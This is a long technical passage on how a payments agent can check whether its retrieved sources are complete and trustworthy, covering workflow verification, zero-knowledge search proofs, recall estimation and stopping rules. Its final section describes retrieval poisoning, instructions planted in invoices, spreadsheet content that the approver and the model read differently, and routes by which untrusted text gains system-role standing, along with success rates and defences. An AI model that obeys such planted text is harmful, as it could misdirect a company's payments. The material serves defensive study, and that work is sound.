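A known total can also reveal a gap. In the survey's example, Marie Curie received 37 awards and a database lists two, so its recall is 2 ÷ 37, or about 5%. Similarly, the number of amendments in a contracts database can reveal that one is missing.

A matching count proves completeness only if the records are correct and none is a duplicate. If the archive contains two scans of amendment 1 and none of amendment 2, the agent has two documents and the count matches. The agent should check the amendment numbers as well as the count.

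### Required sources, numbered records and cross-references

Often nobody will sign a completeness statement. Other kinds of knowledge can still reveal some gaps, though they rarely prove that there are none.

A list of required sources works for documents that every case must have. If each payment for goods needs a delivery record and the context has none, that record is missing. But such a list, like American Express's gate, can't show how many amendments to expect.

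Past records can help to write the list of needed sources. Razniewski and colleagues describe a method for finding properties that every member of a group must have, even if the database is incomplete. It checks whether a property is recorded equally often in different subgroups. Being married fails the test for women because the share recorded as married is different for royal consorts than for other women. On two large public databases, 80% of the properties that the method identified as obligatory were, but it found only 40% of all obligatory properties. A company could apply the same idea to its old payments and have a person review the results. Delivery records would fail the test across all purchases, since services don't have them, but might pass it for goods.

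An agent can use numbering to detect a missing record only if it has a later one in the series. An agent that has amendments 1 and 3 should look for amendment 2, but one that has only 1 and 2 can't tell from the numbering that amendment 3 exists. Nor can it detect a missing amendment when the contract has only one. Missing the latest amendment is more harmful than missing an earlier one, because the latest often sets the current price.

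Cross-references have a similar weakness because they usually point to earlier documents. Amendment 2 may refer to amendment 1, but the original contract can't refer to an amendment made after the parties signed it. Newer documents are a better place to look. If the July purchase order includes "price as per amendment 1", the agent learns that the amendment exists and can search for it. It should follow every such reference and stop if it can't find the document. Finding no unresolved references is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, since an order may not refer to the amendment.

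### Checking before a run that each step gets its inputs

Even if every source is available, the agent may fail to fetch one or to pass on what it fetched. A developer can look for such gaps before any invoice arrives. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs.

The system represents the agent's work as a graph of steps and lists what each step reads and writes. It first checks that every variable a step reads is either an initial input or the output of an earlier step. In one faulty workflow, four searches ran in parallel, but no step collected their results, so the later step that was supposed to merge them had nothing to read.

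A variable can also exist without having the right contents. Lean4Agent therefore gives each step preconditions, which must hold before it runs, and postconditions, which should hold afterwards. For every step, it checks that

conditions established by earlier steps ⇒ preconditions of this step

In another example, one step searches a paper for evidence and saves a list of "snippets", each with its text and source. The next step must write an answer from this evidence, but it requires "passages" with page numbers and a summary. No step produces either of these, so Lean rejects the workflow and reports the step and the missing data.

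The check assumes that if a step's preconditions hold, the language model can carry out the step and achieve its postconditions. The paper calls this assumption LLMExec. A language model also writes the conditions from each step's instructions. People reviewed 1,460 of these conditions and found 36 errors, but correcting them didn't change whether any workflow passed.

#### Does passing the check improve results?

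Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the workflows. For each of two benchmarks, they compared three workflows that passed with three that failed. Averaged over five models, the workflows that passed solved 58% of a set of hard programming problems, compared with 43% for those that failed. On questions about AI papers, the figures were 37% and 28%. With only three workflows in each group, some of the difference may come from their other features.

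Repairing a faulty workflow is a better test because the rest of the workflow stays the same. In one programming workflow, the steps had no access to earlier steps' findings. Adding that access raised GPT-5.2's score from 52% to 62% and GLM-5's from 48% to 60%. In a workflow for answering questions about papers, the final step received verdicts on the possible answers but not the reasons for those verdicts. Including the reasons raised GLM-5's score from 22% to 43%.

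Asking a language model to judge the workflows was less reliable. GPT-5.5 gave scores of 2, 0 and 8 to the three programming workflows that passed, and 4, 5 and 8 to the three that failed. Wang and colleagues found that the model often failed to identify which information each step could access.

For the invoice agent, a developer could make "list of amendments" and "current completeness statement" preconditions of the payment step. If no earlier step fetches the statement, the check finds this before the first payment. But the check can't distinguish between the two worlds, because the workflow is the same in both. A search that misses the amendment returns an empty list, which still meets the precondition. To stop the payment, the agent also has to check the actual values during the run.

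### Proving that a search was done correctly

Suppose an outside company stores the contracts and runs the searches. It could search less thoroughly to save money, or answer from last month's copy, and the client would see only a plausible list of documents. Cryptographic proofs can detect this. Qiu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *V3DB*, describe a system that works in three stages:

1. **Commit.** The provider publishes a short fingerprint of a snapshot of the collection and its index. To calculate it, the provider hashes every record, then hashes groups of these hashes together until a single one remains, so a change to any record changes the result. V3DB adds a separate hash for the tables it uses to compress the embeddings.
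2. **Search.** The client sends the embedding of its question, and the provider returns the documents that the search ranks highest.
3. **Prove.** If the client disputes the result, the provider produces a proof that the published search procedure returns exactly this list on the snapshot with this fingerprint.

The proof is zero-knowledge, so the client can check it without learning anything else about the collection. This matters if the archive also holds other companies' contracts.

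V3DB's search divides the embeddings into clusters. For each question, it picks the closest clusters, estimates how far each passage in them is from the question, and returns the closest passages. Because sorting the passages inside the proof would take a lot of computation, the provider sorts them in advance. The proof then only has to show that the sorted list contains the same entries as the original and that the top results are the closest.

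To show that two lists x and y contain the same L entries, the proof compares two products at a random number α:

(α − x₁)(α − x₂)…(α − x_L) = (α − y₁)(α − y₂)…(α − y_L)

Changing the order of the entries doesn't change the product. If the original distances are 5, 2 and 9 and the provider replaces the 2 with a 7, the two products are different polynomials, which are equal for at most two values of α. Since α is chosen at random from a huge range, the replacement will almost certainly fail the check, so the provider can't drop a passage that the search considered without being detected.

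*Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) does the same for HNSW, an index in which a search follows links between neighbouring embeddings. This is harder because the number of steps depends on the question, while the proof requires a fixed number. Atlas limits the number of steps and cuts off any search that exceeds the limit. When the limit allowed 95% of searches to finish, the share that found the closest item fell by less than one percentage point on the datasets with whole-number embeddings.

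#### What the proofs cost

*VeriRAG* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also presents proofs for cluster-based search, and *zkRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents them for HNSW. The systems ran on different hardware, so the times in the table are only roughly comparable.

| System | Collection | Time to prove one search | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3DB | 1 million embeddings of 128 numbers | 6–29 s, depending on the settings | Milliseconds |
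| VeriRAG | 37 GB of data | 96 s | 3 s |
| Atlas | 1 million embeddings of 128 numbers | 0.8 s | 0.04 s |
| Atlas | 100 million embeddings of 128 numbers | 2.0 s | 0.07 s |
| Atlas | 1 million embeddings of 960 numbers | 36.7 s | 1.9 s |

Avramov and colleagues also compared Atlas with zkRAG, using the same search settings and similar processors. On a single thread, Atlas took 18.6 seconds and zkRAG took 51.5.

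Atlas does most of the computation that depends on collection size only once, when the provider builds the index, so a collection 100 times larger took only 2.5 times as long per search. Longer embeddings are a bigger problem. In a full question-answering system with text embeddings, a proof took 13.3 seconds at the most accurate setting. Compressing the embeddings to 128 numbers reduced this to 4.3 seconds, but lowered answer quality by 3.5 to 6.1 points on a 100-point scale.

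These times are acceptable for an invoice, which can wait a minute. The hardware requirements are a bigger concern, since V3DB's experiments ran on a server with 256 processor cores and its largest test used 447 GiB of memory. V3DB reduces the computing load by producing a proof only when a client challenges a result. A company that runs its own archive has less reason to use these proofs, because it can inspect the search software directly.

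### What a valid proof doesn't cover

If nobody uploaded the amendment, the snapshot won't contain it. The provider can then honestly prove that the search returned the right list, and the agent will still overpay. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee applies only to the snapshot, which could be out of date or manipulated. They leave it to each application to establish which snapshot is current, for example through a public log of fingerprints. The agent should check the snapshot's date as well as the proof.

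Atlas's guarantee is narrower still, because it covers the index and not the underlying database. An index could contain the amendment but have no links leading to it, so no search would reach it. Proving that the provider built the index properly would require a separate method.

Even with a good index, a correct approximate search can miss the closest passage. At V3DB's more accurate setting, the closest item came first in 50% of searches on one standard dataset and 19% on another. It was among the first 100 results in 96% of searches on the first dataset and 52% on the second. With the settings in the table, Atlas found the closest item more than 90% of the time on each dataset. When either system misses an item, the proof is still valid because the search followed the published procedure.

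An exact search would avoid these misses, but the proof would have to cover the distance to every passage. Qiu and colleagues consider this impractical for large collections. Such a proof would be much easier for one supplier's 40 documents, but the agent could also read all 40.

The most serious limit is that similarity doesn't measure whether the agent needs a document. If the amendment ranks 60th for a question about filter prices and the agent asks for five passages, even an exact search with a perfect proof leaves it out.

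A proof about a sorted register would be more useful to an accounts department than one about a similarity search. Avramov and colleagues describe a standard way to prove that a value is missing from a sorted list, which is to show the two adjacent entries it would fall between. Suppose a register lists amendments by supplier number, and the provider has published the register's fingerprint. If entry 57 belongs to supplier 113 and entry 58 to supplier 116, the register contains no amendment for supplier 114. Together with the legal department's statement that the register is complete, this proves that the original price of €25 still applies. If a clerk never entered the amendment, the proof is still valid, but the legal department's statement is false.

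## Can a system estimate how much it has missed?

Even if nobody will vouch that a register is complete, a company can estimate how many relevant documents its searches miss. Lawyers and medical researchers face the same problem, because they often have to find nearly everything on a subject in collections too large to read in full. An estimate can show whether the search is good enough to rely on in general, but by the two-worlds argument it can't show whether a particular contract has a missing amendment.

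### Sampling the unread documents

Suppose an accounts department searches its archive for every document that changes a price, which leaves 100,000 documents that the search didn't return. Someone reads 300 of these, chosen at random, and finds none that changes a price. If a share p of the unread documents were relevant, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)^300

This equals 5% when p is about 1%, so the department can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the unread documents are relevant. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 ÷ n for a sample of n with no relevant items. But 1% of 100,000 documents is still 1,000.

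The minimum recall this implies depends on how many relevant documents the search found. Recall is at least 90% if the search found 9,000, but could be as low as 17% if it found 200.

Sampling is a very slow way to rule out rare items. To show with the same confidence that the unread pile holds fewer than ten relevant documents, a reviewer would have to read about 26,000 unread documents and find none that are relevant. To rule out a single missing amendment, they would have to read 95,000.

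The calculation also assumes that the sample is random and that the reader recognises every relevant document. The newest 300 documents are not a random sample. If the reader overlooks one in five relevant documents, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.25%. If the reader never recognises an amendment that only says "replace clause 7.2", the sample provides no information about such amendments. Finding one relevant document among the 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, or 1,600 documents.

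### Comparing two searches

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works with two searches. Suppose one search finds 60 relevant documents, another finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. The second search found half of the first search's documents, so it presumably finds about half of all relevant documents. Since it found 50, there should be about 100:

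estimated total = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

Together the searches found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different documents, so about 20 remain unseen. With counts this small, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 85 to 115.

The method assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that documents found by one search are no more or less likely than others to be found by the second. Real searches usually break this assumption because the same documents are easy for both to find, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose the archive actually holds 150 relevant documents, 50 of which use wording that neither search can match. If the searches perform as before on the other 100, the estimate is still 100, and the department expects 20 missing documents when there are 70. If the searches specialise in different documents, the estimate is too high. For example, it would be 300 if the two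 searches above shared only 10 documents.

For the filter contract, an embedding search and a keyword search might both return the original contract and miss the amendment. The estimated total is then 1 × 1 ÷ 1 = 1, so nothing appears to be missing. Someone who keeps separate records, such as the supplier, would provide a better second list, although a supplier has a motive to leave out an amendment that lowered its price.

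### When to stop reading

Lawyers who must hand over documents in a lawsuit, and researchers who review all the studies of a medical test, often use technology-assisted review. A program ranks the documents by likely relevance, and people read from the top of the list. They need a rule for when to stop. Most rules aim for a certain recall, and some use the estimates above. For example, a 2025 paper by Bron and colleagues uses Chao's estimator, which is related to the capture-recapture formula.

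Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, propose stopping when the evidence settles the decision, whatever the recall. They consider someone who wants to know whether a diagnostic test is good enough, for example whether its sensitivity (the share of ill people it detects) is above 75%. After each relevant study, a statistical model combines the results so far into an estimate p̂ with a 95% margin of error. With θ as the required value, reading stops when

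p̂ − margin > θ or p̂ + margin < θ

If the studies so far give a sensitivity of 85%, plus or minus 7 points, the whole range is above 75% and the reader can stop. At 80%, plus or minus 7 points, the range extends below 75%, so the reader continues.

They tested this rule, called Confidence Boundary, on 135 questions from published reviews, each with at least five usable studies. They checked whether the decision at the stopping point matched the decision based on all the studies. One set of decisions was about sensitivity, and the other was about whether the false positive rate was below 10%.

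| Rule | Reading stops when | Relevant studies read | Documents left unread | Same decision on false positives | Same decision on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% recall | The reader has found 70% of the relevant studies | 75% | 90% | 96% | 89% |
| Knee | New relevant studies become much rarer | 91% | 75% | 99% | 98% |
| SCAL | The reader reaches a cutoff based on an estimated total | 98% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
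| Target | The reader has found all five relevant studies from an earlier random sample | 99.9% | 33% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Confidence Boundary | The evidence settles the decision | 31% (false positives), 42% (sensitivity) | 85%, 74% | 97% | 93% |

The first rule can serve only as a benchmark, because nobody knows the true number of relevant studies during a real review. The target rule is safe, but finding five relevant studies by random sampling takes a lot of reading.

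Confidence Boundary saved the most reading of the usable rules in the table for questions about false positives. For sensitivity, the knee rule looks better, because it left the same share of documents unread and agreed with the full evidence more often. Confidence Boundary's clearer advantage is that it sometimes reads to the end, as it did for 10% of the questions about false positives and 22% of those about sensitivity. It was also the best of the rules at stopping only when the full evidence could settle the question.

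A second rule, Harmonic Shrinkage, doesn't use the margin of error and ends the search once every estimate so far differs enough from θ. At the chosen setting, one study with a sensitivity of at least 81% is enough to end the search. Under this rule, only about 18% of the relevant studies were read, but the decision on sensitivity was different in 19% of cases.

Confidence-based stopping suits medical tests because each study measures the same quantity again, so a new one usually moves the average only a little. But in contract documents, a single amendment can replace the price entirely. If the contract, order and invoice all give €25, the estimate has no variation and the rule would stop, even though an undiscovered amendment could set a different price. A sufficiency rater has the same weakness because it also judges only the evidence already found.

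### How much agents miss

To measure recall directly, researchers need questions for which they know the complete answer. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 such questions across 17 fields, and most of the questions ask for a list. One asks for every country with 1 to 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data from 2023. Fixing the source and the year keeps the right answer from changing. Three reviewers researched each question without seeing the reference answer, and the team then resolved any differences or removed the question.

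The main score, F1, falls when a list has wrong or missing items. A stricter score counts only lists with every correct item and nothing else. In the original tests, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent did best on both, with an F1 of 81.9 and 66.1% of answers fully correct. Another 10.3% of its answers included every correct item but added wrong ones, 10.0% had no correct items, and about 14% had some but not all of the correct items. Running the agent eight times instead of once raised the share of fully correct answers from 67% to 86%, which suggests that separate runs often make different mistakes.

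Models have improved a great deal since then. Kimi (2026) reported F1 scores in July of 95.0 for its own Kimi K3, 94.2 for Claude Fable 5 and 93.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. An agent can average 95 and still return many incomplete lists. If it finds four of five items and adds nothing wrong, its F1 for that question is 89, so 45% of its lists could have such a gap and the average would still be 95 if its other lists were perfect. OpenRouter (2026) reports accuracy, which isn't directly comparable with F1. Its best result in August was 77.0%, for Claude Opus 5 with up to 25 rounds of searching.

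Agents do much worse when the question doesn't define exactly what belongs in the answer. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven research agents the topics of 72 highly cited, expert-written surveys about language models and checked how many of the 3,815 papers cited in those surveys, about 53 per survey, the agents found.

| Agent | Expert-cited papers found | Share of listed papers that the experts cited |
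|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.9% | 29.3% |
| Gemini | 15.2% | 18.9% |
| Grok | 12.8% | 29.4% |
| Perplexity | 6.6% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen | 4.4% | 7.8% |
| Doubao | 3.2% | 3.8% |

A re-test with three newer agents and a neutral description of each topic reached at most 25.1%, mainly because the agents listed more papers. These figures probably overstate how much useful information the agents missed, because two experts would not cite the same 53 papers and an agent gets no credit for finding a different paper with the same result. Still, the contrast with *DeepSearchQA* suggests that an invoice agent would find a larger share of the signed amendments than of everything that might affect the price.

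#### Searches that stop finding anything new

A lack of new results is an unreliable sign that an agent's search is complete, as Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) show in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*. They recorded which relevant documents seven agents had found after each step, using three collections with known relevant documents. Recall rose in the first few steps and then flattened, while the agents kept searching and increasingly retrieved documents they had already seen.

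The agents often finished with low recall. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions, the best agent made an average of 75 searches per question and found 65% of the relevant documents. The others found between 19% and 61%. A search can therefore stop turning up new relevant documents because the agent keeps making similar queries, even though many remain. The knee rule has the same weakness, since it can't distinguish a collection with no relevant documents left from a search method that has stopped finding them.

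Soudani and colleagues added a controller that monitors the search and tells the agent to continue, change direction or stop. Its most useful signal is novelty:

novelty = documents not seen before ÷ documents returned by this search

If a search returns five documents and the agent has already seen four, novelty is 0.2. The controller also checks how much consecutive queries differ and whether they are still on topic. On BrowseComp-Plus, it also checks how many parts of the question the evidence covers. When the search stalls, a language model criticises the search and writes a substantially different query.

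On BrowseComp-Plus, this raised recall for all seven agents. Tongyi-DR gained the most accuracy, and its recall rose from 48% to 59% while its searches fell from 78 to 34 per question. The best agent improved only from 65% to 67%. The controller can also stop too soon. On NeuCLIR, another of the collections, it halved one agent's searches and lowered its recall from 52% to 43%. The agents used small or older models, such as GPT-oss-20b and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer ones may stall less. In practice, an agent should try a different kind of search before treating a lack of new results as evidence that nothing is left to find. For example, if a search for "filter price" stops producing anything new, it could look up the contract number.

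### Can an agent estimate its own completeness?

The simplest estimator would be the agent itself, if it could judge how much it had found. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests both how much agents find and how well they estimate it. It splits 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 machine learning surveys into passages, averaging 46 per article and 103 per survey. The agent sees only a document's summary and writes queries to find the rest. Each query returns every passage whose embedding is similar enough to the query's. Completeness is the share of passages the agent has retrieved by the end.

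The best results were 42.5% on Wikipedia, by GPT-oss-20b, and 29.2% on the surveys, by Gemini 2.0 Flash. All six models were small or older, chosen partly to limit costs, so the results don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 would do. The test is also strict enough that a good query can fail to return the right passage. The query "Maserati MC12 0-60 mph acceleration time and curb weight" matched the passage about acceleration with a similarity of 0.697, only slightly above the required 0.65.

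How the system presented earlier results made a large difference. GPT-oss-20b found 30.2% of the Wikipedia passages when its context contained the full history of queries and results, and 42.5% when it contained each retrieved passage only once. When Kim and colleagues showed the models the article's outline with the missing passages marked, Qwen3-235B's result rose from 41.0% to 57.6%. A real search has no such outline, but a numbered list of amendments provides similar help.

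The topic mattered more than the model. Completeness ranged from 10% to 19% on biomedical articles and from 40% to 68% on articles about cars. So a company that measures its agent's recall on contracts can't assume the same recall for emails.

#### The models' own estimates

To test the estimates separately from the searches, Kim and colleagues gave every model the same random selections of passages and asked what share of the document each selection covered. They scored the estimates with R², which is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. Four of the six models had a negative R² on both collections. The best, GPT-oss-120b, scored 0.43 on Wikipedia and 0.45 on the surveys, and the worst, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored −1.55 and −1.41.

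All the models tended to overestimate how complete a selection was when it contained very few of the passages. Gemini 2.0 Flash often rated such selections as nearly complete. This is the most dangerous kind of error for an agent, because the agent would stop searching early and act without most of the passages.

#### Turning estimates into guarantees

Conformal calibration uses a model's past errors to put a reliable range around its new estimates, even if the estimates are poor. It takes four steps:

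1. Collect n cases in which the true completeness c is known, and ask the model for its estimate ĉ in each.
2. Calculate the error |c − ĉ| for every case and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. For a 90% guarantee, take the error at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. This is the half-width q.
4. For each new estimate, report the range from ĉ − q to ĉ + q.

Kim and colleagues used 297 Wikipedia cases, so q is the 269th smallest error. If a new case comes from the same source as these, its error is equally likely to have any of the 298 possible ranks. The chance that it is among the 269 smallest is 269 ÷ 298, or about 90%. This argument holds for any model, but a poor model produces a wide range.

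The ranges were very wide. On Wikipedia, GPT-oss-120b had the smallest half-width, 0.378, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's was 0.742. If GPT-oss-120b estimates that it has found 60% of the passages, the range is 22% to 98%. Even if it estimates 100%, the method certifies only about 62%, so an agent told to continue until it can certify 90% would never stop. The surveys gave nearly the same result, with a half-width of 0.367.

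The estimates contributed little. The test cases were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 100% complete, so a program that always answered "50%" would have a half-width of about 0.45, and only GPT-oss-120b did better. Since an agent mainly needs to know the lowest plausible completeness, a one-sided version of the method could give a somewhat tighter limit.

The guarantee itself also has conditions that a real search may not meet:

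- **The new case must resemble the old ones.** Kim and colleagues calibrated on randomly chosen passages, but a real search finds the easy passages first and leaves out the hard ones. The 90% may not hold for such searches.
- **The 90% is an average over all cases.** It could be much lower for biomedical articles and higher for cars.
- **The agent can't keep checking until it passes.** If it estimates its completeness after every search and stops at the first high value, it is more likely to stop on an overestimate.

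An accounts department could calibrate on its own files by having people list every amendment to a few hundred old contracts and then running the agent's real searches on those contracts. That would address the first condition, but the people making the lists would need a better way to find amendments than the search they are testing.

### Would a missing document change the decision?

All these methods estimate a number or share of missing documents, but a payment depends on what those documents contain. Suppose capture-recapture suggests that 20 relevant documents are unseen. If each has a chance r of reversing the decision, independently of the others, then

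chance of a reversal = 1 − (1 − r)^20

This is about 2% if r is 0.1%, and 18% if r is 1%. The estimate of 20 gives no information about r. Nor can r be reliably estimated from the documents already found, because the missing ones differ from them in whatever way made the search miss them. Most documents about the filters may be delivery notes and routine emails that don't affect the price, while the amendment is both the hardest to find by similarity and the most likely to change the amount.

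Higher recall therefore doesn't guarantee a more reliable decision. In Fletcher and Stevenson's tests, the 70% rule covered three-quarters of the relevant studies and led to a different decision on sensitivity in 11% of cases. Confidence Boundary covered 42% of the relevant studies but led to a different decision in 7% of cases.

A company can avoid estimating r by sampling decisions instead of documents. It could choose 300 past payments at random and have someone recalculate each one after checking with the legal department and the buyer. If all 300 were correct, the earlier calculation gives 95% confidence that at most about 1% of payments are wrong, whatever the cause. For a company that pays 20,000 invoices a year, that could still mean about 200 wrong payments a year. If the company instead made each payment's chance of selection proportional to its amount, the 1% limit would apply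 to the share of money in wrong payments, which usually matters more.

The sample's reliability depends on how the reviewer recalculates the payments. If the reviewer repeats the agent's own search, they will miss the same amendments and approve the same errors. When the reviewer finds a wrong payment, they can trace which document the agent lacked and check other payments under contracts of the same kind.

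## Do the checks hold against someone who tampers with the sources?

The estimates in the previous section assume that documents go missing by accident. A supplier who wants €25 a filter instead of €22, or a fraudster who wants the money sent to another account, will choose to change or hide the document that matters.

### What an attacker may want

| Aim | Invoice example | Checks it defeats |
|---|---|---|
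| Insert a false passage | A forged amendment raises the price to €31 | Relevance, sufficiency, and the rule "prefer the newest source" |
| Make several sources agree | The supplier's invoice, delivery note and account statement all list 400 filters, but it sent 360 | Consistency and majority votes |
| Pass data off as instructions | Text in an invoice tells the agent that this payment needs no approval | Any check that the same model carries out |
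| Suppress a true document | The amendment that lowered the price never reaches the agent | Consistency, sufficiency and faithfulness |

A false passage succeeds only if the search returns it and it then misleads the model, according to the survey *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) found that about a fifth of the altered documents it tested no longer appeared in the search results, so experiments that hand the passage straight to the model overstate the danger. But when a language model had rewritten the document persuasively, 88–95% of the attacks still got through the search.

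Another survey, *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), groups defences by when they act: during the search, during reranking, while the model answers, or afterwards, when someone traces a wrong answer back to its source. Signatures and provenance can help before any of these stages.

### What signatures and provenance establish

A publisher signs a document by combining its hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this text and that nobody has altered it since. A provenance record adds the version and the name of the person who approved it. If both parties must sign every amendment, a forged amendment fails the check however convincing it is.

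A valid signature doesn't show that the text is true or current. A supplier can sign an invoice for filters it never sent, and the original contract still has two valid signatures after an amendment has replaced its price.

Provenance also helps when several sources agree, because it shows who controls each one. The supplier wrote the invoice, the delivery note and the account statement, so the agent should count them as one source even if they share no wording.

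#### When the approver and the model read different things

The person who approved a signed file and the model that reads it can also see different content. People see an Office document as Word or Excel displays it, while the model usually receives text that another program has extracted. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet cell that stores 1,000,000 but is formatted to display thousands. A manager sees $1,000 and approves it, but the model reads 1,000,000 from the same file, so the file's hash is still correct.

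Li examined ten widely used extraction programs and found 19 kinds of content that a person wouldn't see but at least one program extracted, and 12 kinds that a person would see but at least one program dropped. In October 2026, Li gave five specially prepared documents to four chat assistants and four coding agents, ten times each. The systems adopted the misleading reading without comment in 64% of the trials. The rate was 58% for a document that stated a safety limit only in its footer. Four of the systems failed on that document every time and three never did, so a company can learn a lot by testing its own system.

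This can also happen without an attacker. In a sample of 1,000 real Word documents, 56% had text in a footer, and a contract's footer could easily contain "see amendment 1".

Li's defence, Prism, uses the rules of the file format to work out which text is visible and how each value appears, and gives the model only the visible text and the values as displayed. It takes about half a millisecond per document. Unclear cases, such as the reading order of text boxes, go to a slower program that renders the page. A company could also ask the approver to sign the extracted values, such as "unit price 22.00 from 1 July 2026", along with the file.

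### How low-trust text gains a high-trust position

Developers train models to give some parts of the context priority over others. OpenAI's format has five roles, from most to least trusted: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool. If an instruction in a tool result contradicts the system prompt, the model should ignore that instruction. This only works if untrusted text stays in a low role.

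*What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 agent harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and assembles its context, including those of Claude Code and Codex. The researchers put random marker text into possible sources, such as notes, settings and tool descriptions, and checked where it appeared in the requests sent to the model. They confirmed 282 sources, of which 183 (65%) entered the context as system messages and only 30 (11%) as tool results. Harnesses also treated the same kind of file differently. Codex and Claude Code load a project's notes in the user role, while six others load them in the system role.

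Text can gain standing by moving into a source with a higher role or into one that outlasts the task. Suppose a supplier writes in an email that its invoices are approved up to €50,000, and the agent saves this as a note. The email reached the agent as a tool result, but the next day the harness may load the note as a system message, with nothing to show that the claim came from the supplier.

Li and colleagues identified 1,761 possible routes from a lower source to a higher one and tested them with harmless instructions. With GPT-5.5, the instructions reached the higher source and entered a later context on 1,315 routes, and they changed the agent's behaviour on 1,034. The agents tested were mostly coding agents, which write many files, so a payments agent that can save only a few kinds of note should have fewer routes.

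They propose three remedies:

- Harnesses should load fewer sources.
- They should filter out instructions that try to gain a higher role or a longer life.
- Vendors should publish a context manifest, which lists every source with its role, its scope and the conditions for loading it. The model for this is the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program.

The makers of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have already released versions that address some of the problems. A manifest would show a company that its agent's notes load as system messages, but it wouldn't stop a supplier's claim from getting into them. For that, the harness could apply a simple rule to everything the agent writes:

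trust level of a note = lowest trust level among the items it was written from

The drawback is that most of a payments agent's notes draw on some supplier's document and would get the lowest level. The agent could still use them as claims to check, but not as permissions. The approval limit is safest in the payment tool's code, where no text in the context can change it.

### Answering from each passage separately

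The defences so far don't help when an attacker controls a source that the agent has to read, such as a public web page. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defence for this case called RobustRAG. The model answers the question from each passage separately, so a bad passage can corrupt only its own answer, and the system then combines the answers.

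For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a vote. Suppose ten passages vote 7 to 3. If an attacker alters one of the seven, the result is 6 to 4 and the answer stands. If the attacker alters two, the vote is tied at 5 to 5. In general, the winner survives m altered passages if

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > 2m

For free text, RobustRAG counts how many answers contain each keyword, drops the rare keywords and asks the model to answer from the rest. It counts a keyword only once per answer, so repeating it doesn't help an attacker. Another version adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each possible next word.

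Xiang and colleagues tested a defence called RobustRAG with ten passages from Google Search, one of them corrupted. Without the defence, a planted instruction made two 7-billion-parameter models give the attacker's answer to 66–97% of short-answer questions. With it, attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time.

The RobustRAG paper also reports certified accuracy, the share of questions whose answer is provably correct whatever the bad passage contains. Certified accuracy was 69–71% for multiple choice but only 26–38% for short answers, where accuracy without an attack was 53–71%. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

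#### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if the attacker controls no more than a few of the passages. With five bad passages out of ten, certified accuracy was zero. The honest passages containing the answer must also outnumber the bad ones, and each of them must contain the whole answer.

The last condition rules out many business questions, including how much the company owes. No single document gives the total, so none of the untampered passages yields the right answer to count in the vote. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder ones into parts.

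The agent could ask for the price and the quantity separately, but then there may be too few sources. Hundreds of web pages give the height of Mount Everest, but the current price may appear only in a single amendment. That amendment is outvoted, as it was under the majority rule, because a defence that discards lone passages does so whether they are true or false.

### Newer defences

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each passage separately, but uses these answers only to choose passages. An inference model checks the answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets tie, it keeps the one with higher-ranked passages. The answering model then reads the chosen passages together.

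The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten passages, one containing a planted instruction. The first three columns give the percentage of correct short answers, and the last two give a language model's scores for biographies, out of 100.

| Method | Answers, no attack | Attack on the top passage | Attack on the lowest passage | Biographies, no attack | Attack on the lowest passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
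| Ordinary RAG | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG protects against tampered sources about as well as RobustRAG or better, and it loses almost no accuracy when there is no attack. The improvement is largest for biographies, because RobustRAG reduces answers to keywords, which loses most of the content of a long answer.

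The proof assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the passages and that the contradiction test rarely errs. It also covers only large numbers of passages, so the evidence for ten passages comes from experiments. In those experiments, the system removed any passage from which the model answered "I don't know". That rule would remove a delivery record when the question is about the amount owed.

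Preferring higher-ranked passages suits web search, where search engines have fought manipulation for decades. Xiang and colleagues chose not to rely on rank because attackers can influence it. Their caution seems right for a company archive, where the supplier writes many of the documents and rank usually reflects only how closely a document's wording matches the question.

#### A bound on embeddings

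*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines passages by their embeddings. The system forms all 56 combinations of three from eight passages and finds the one that lies closest to more than half of the others. It then gives the model a weighted average of that combination's embeddings.

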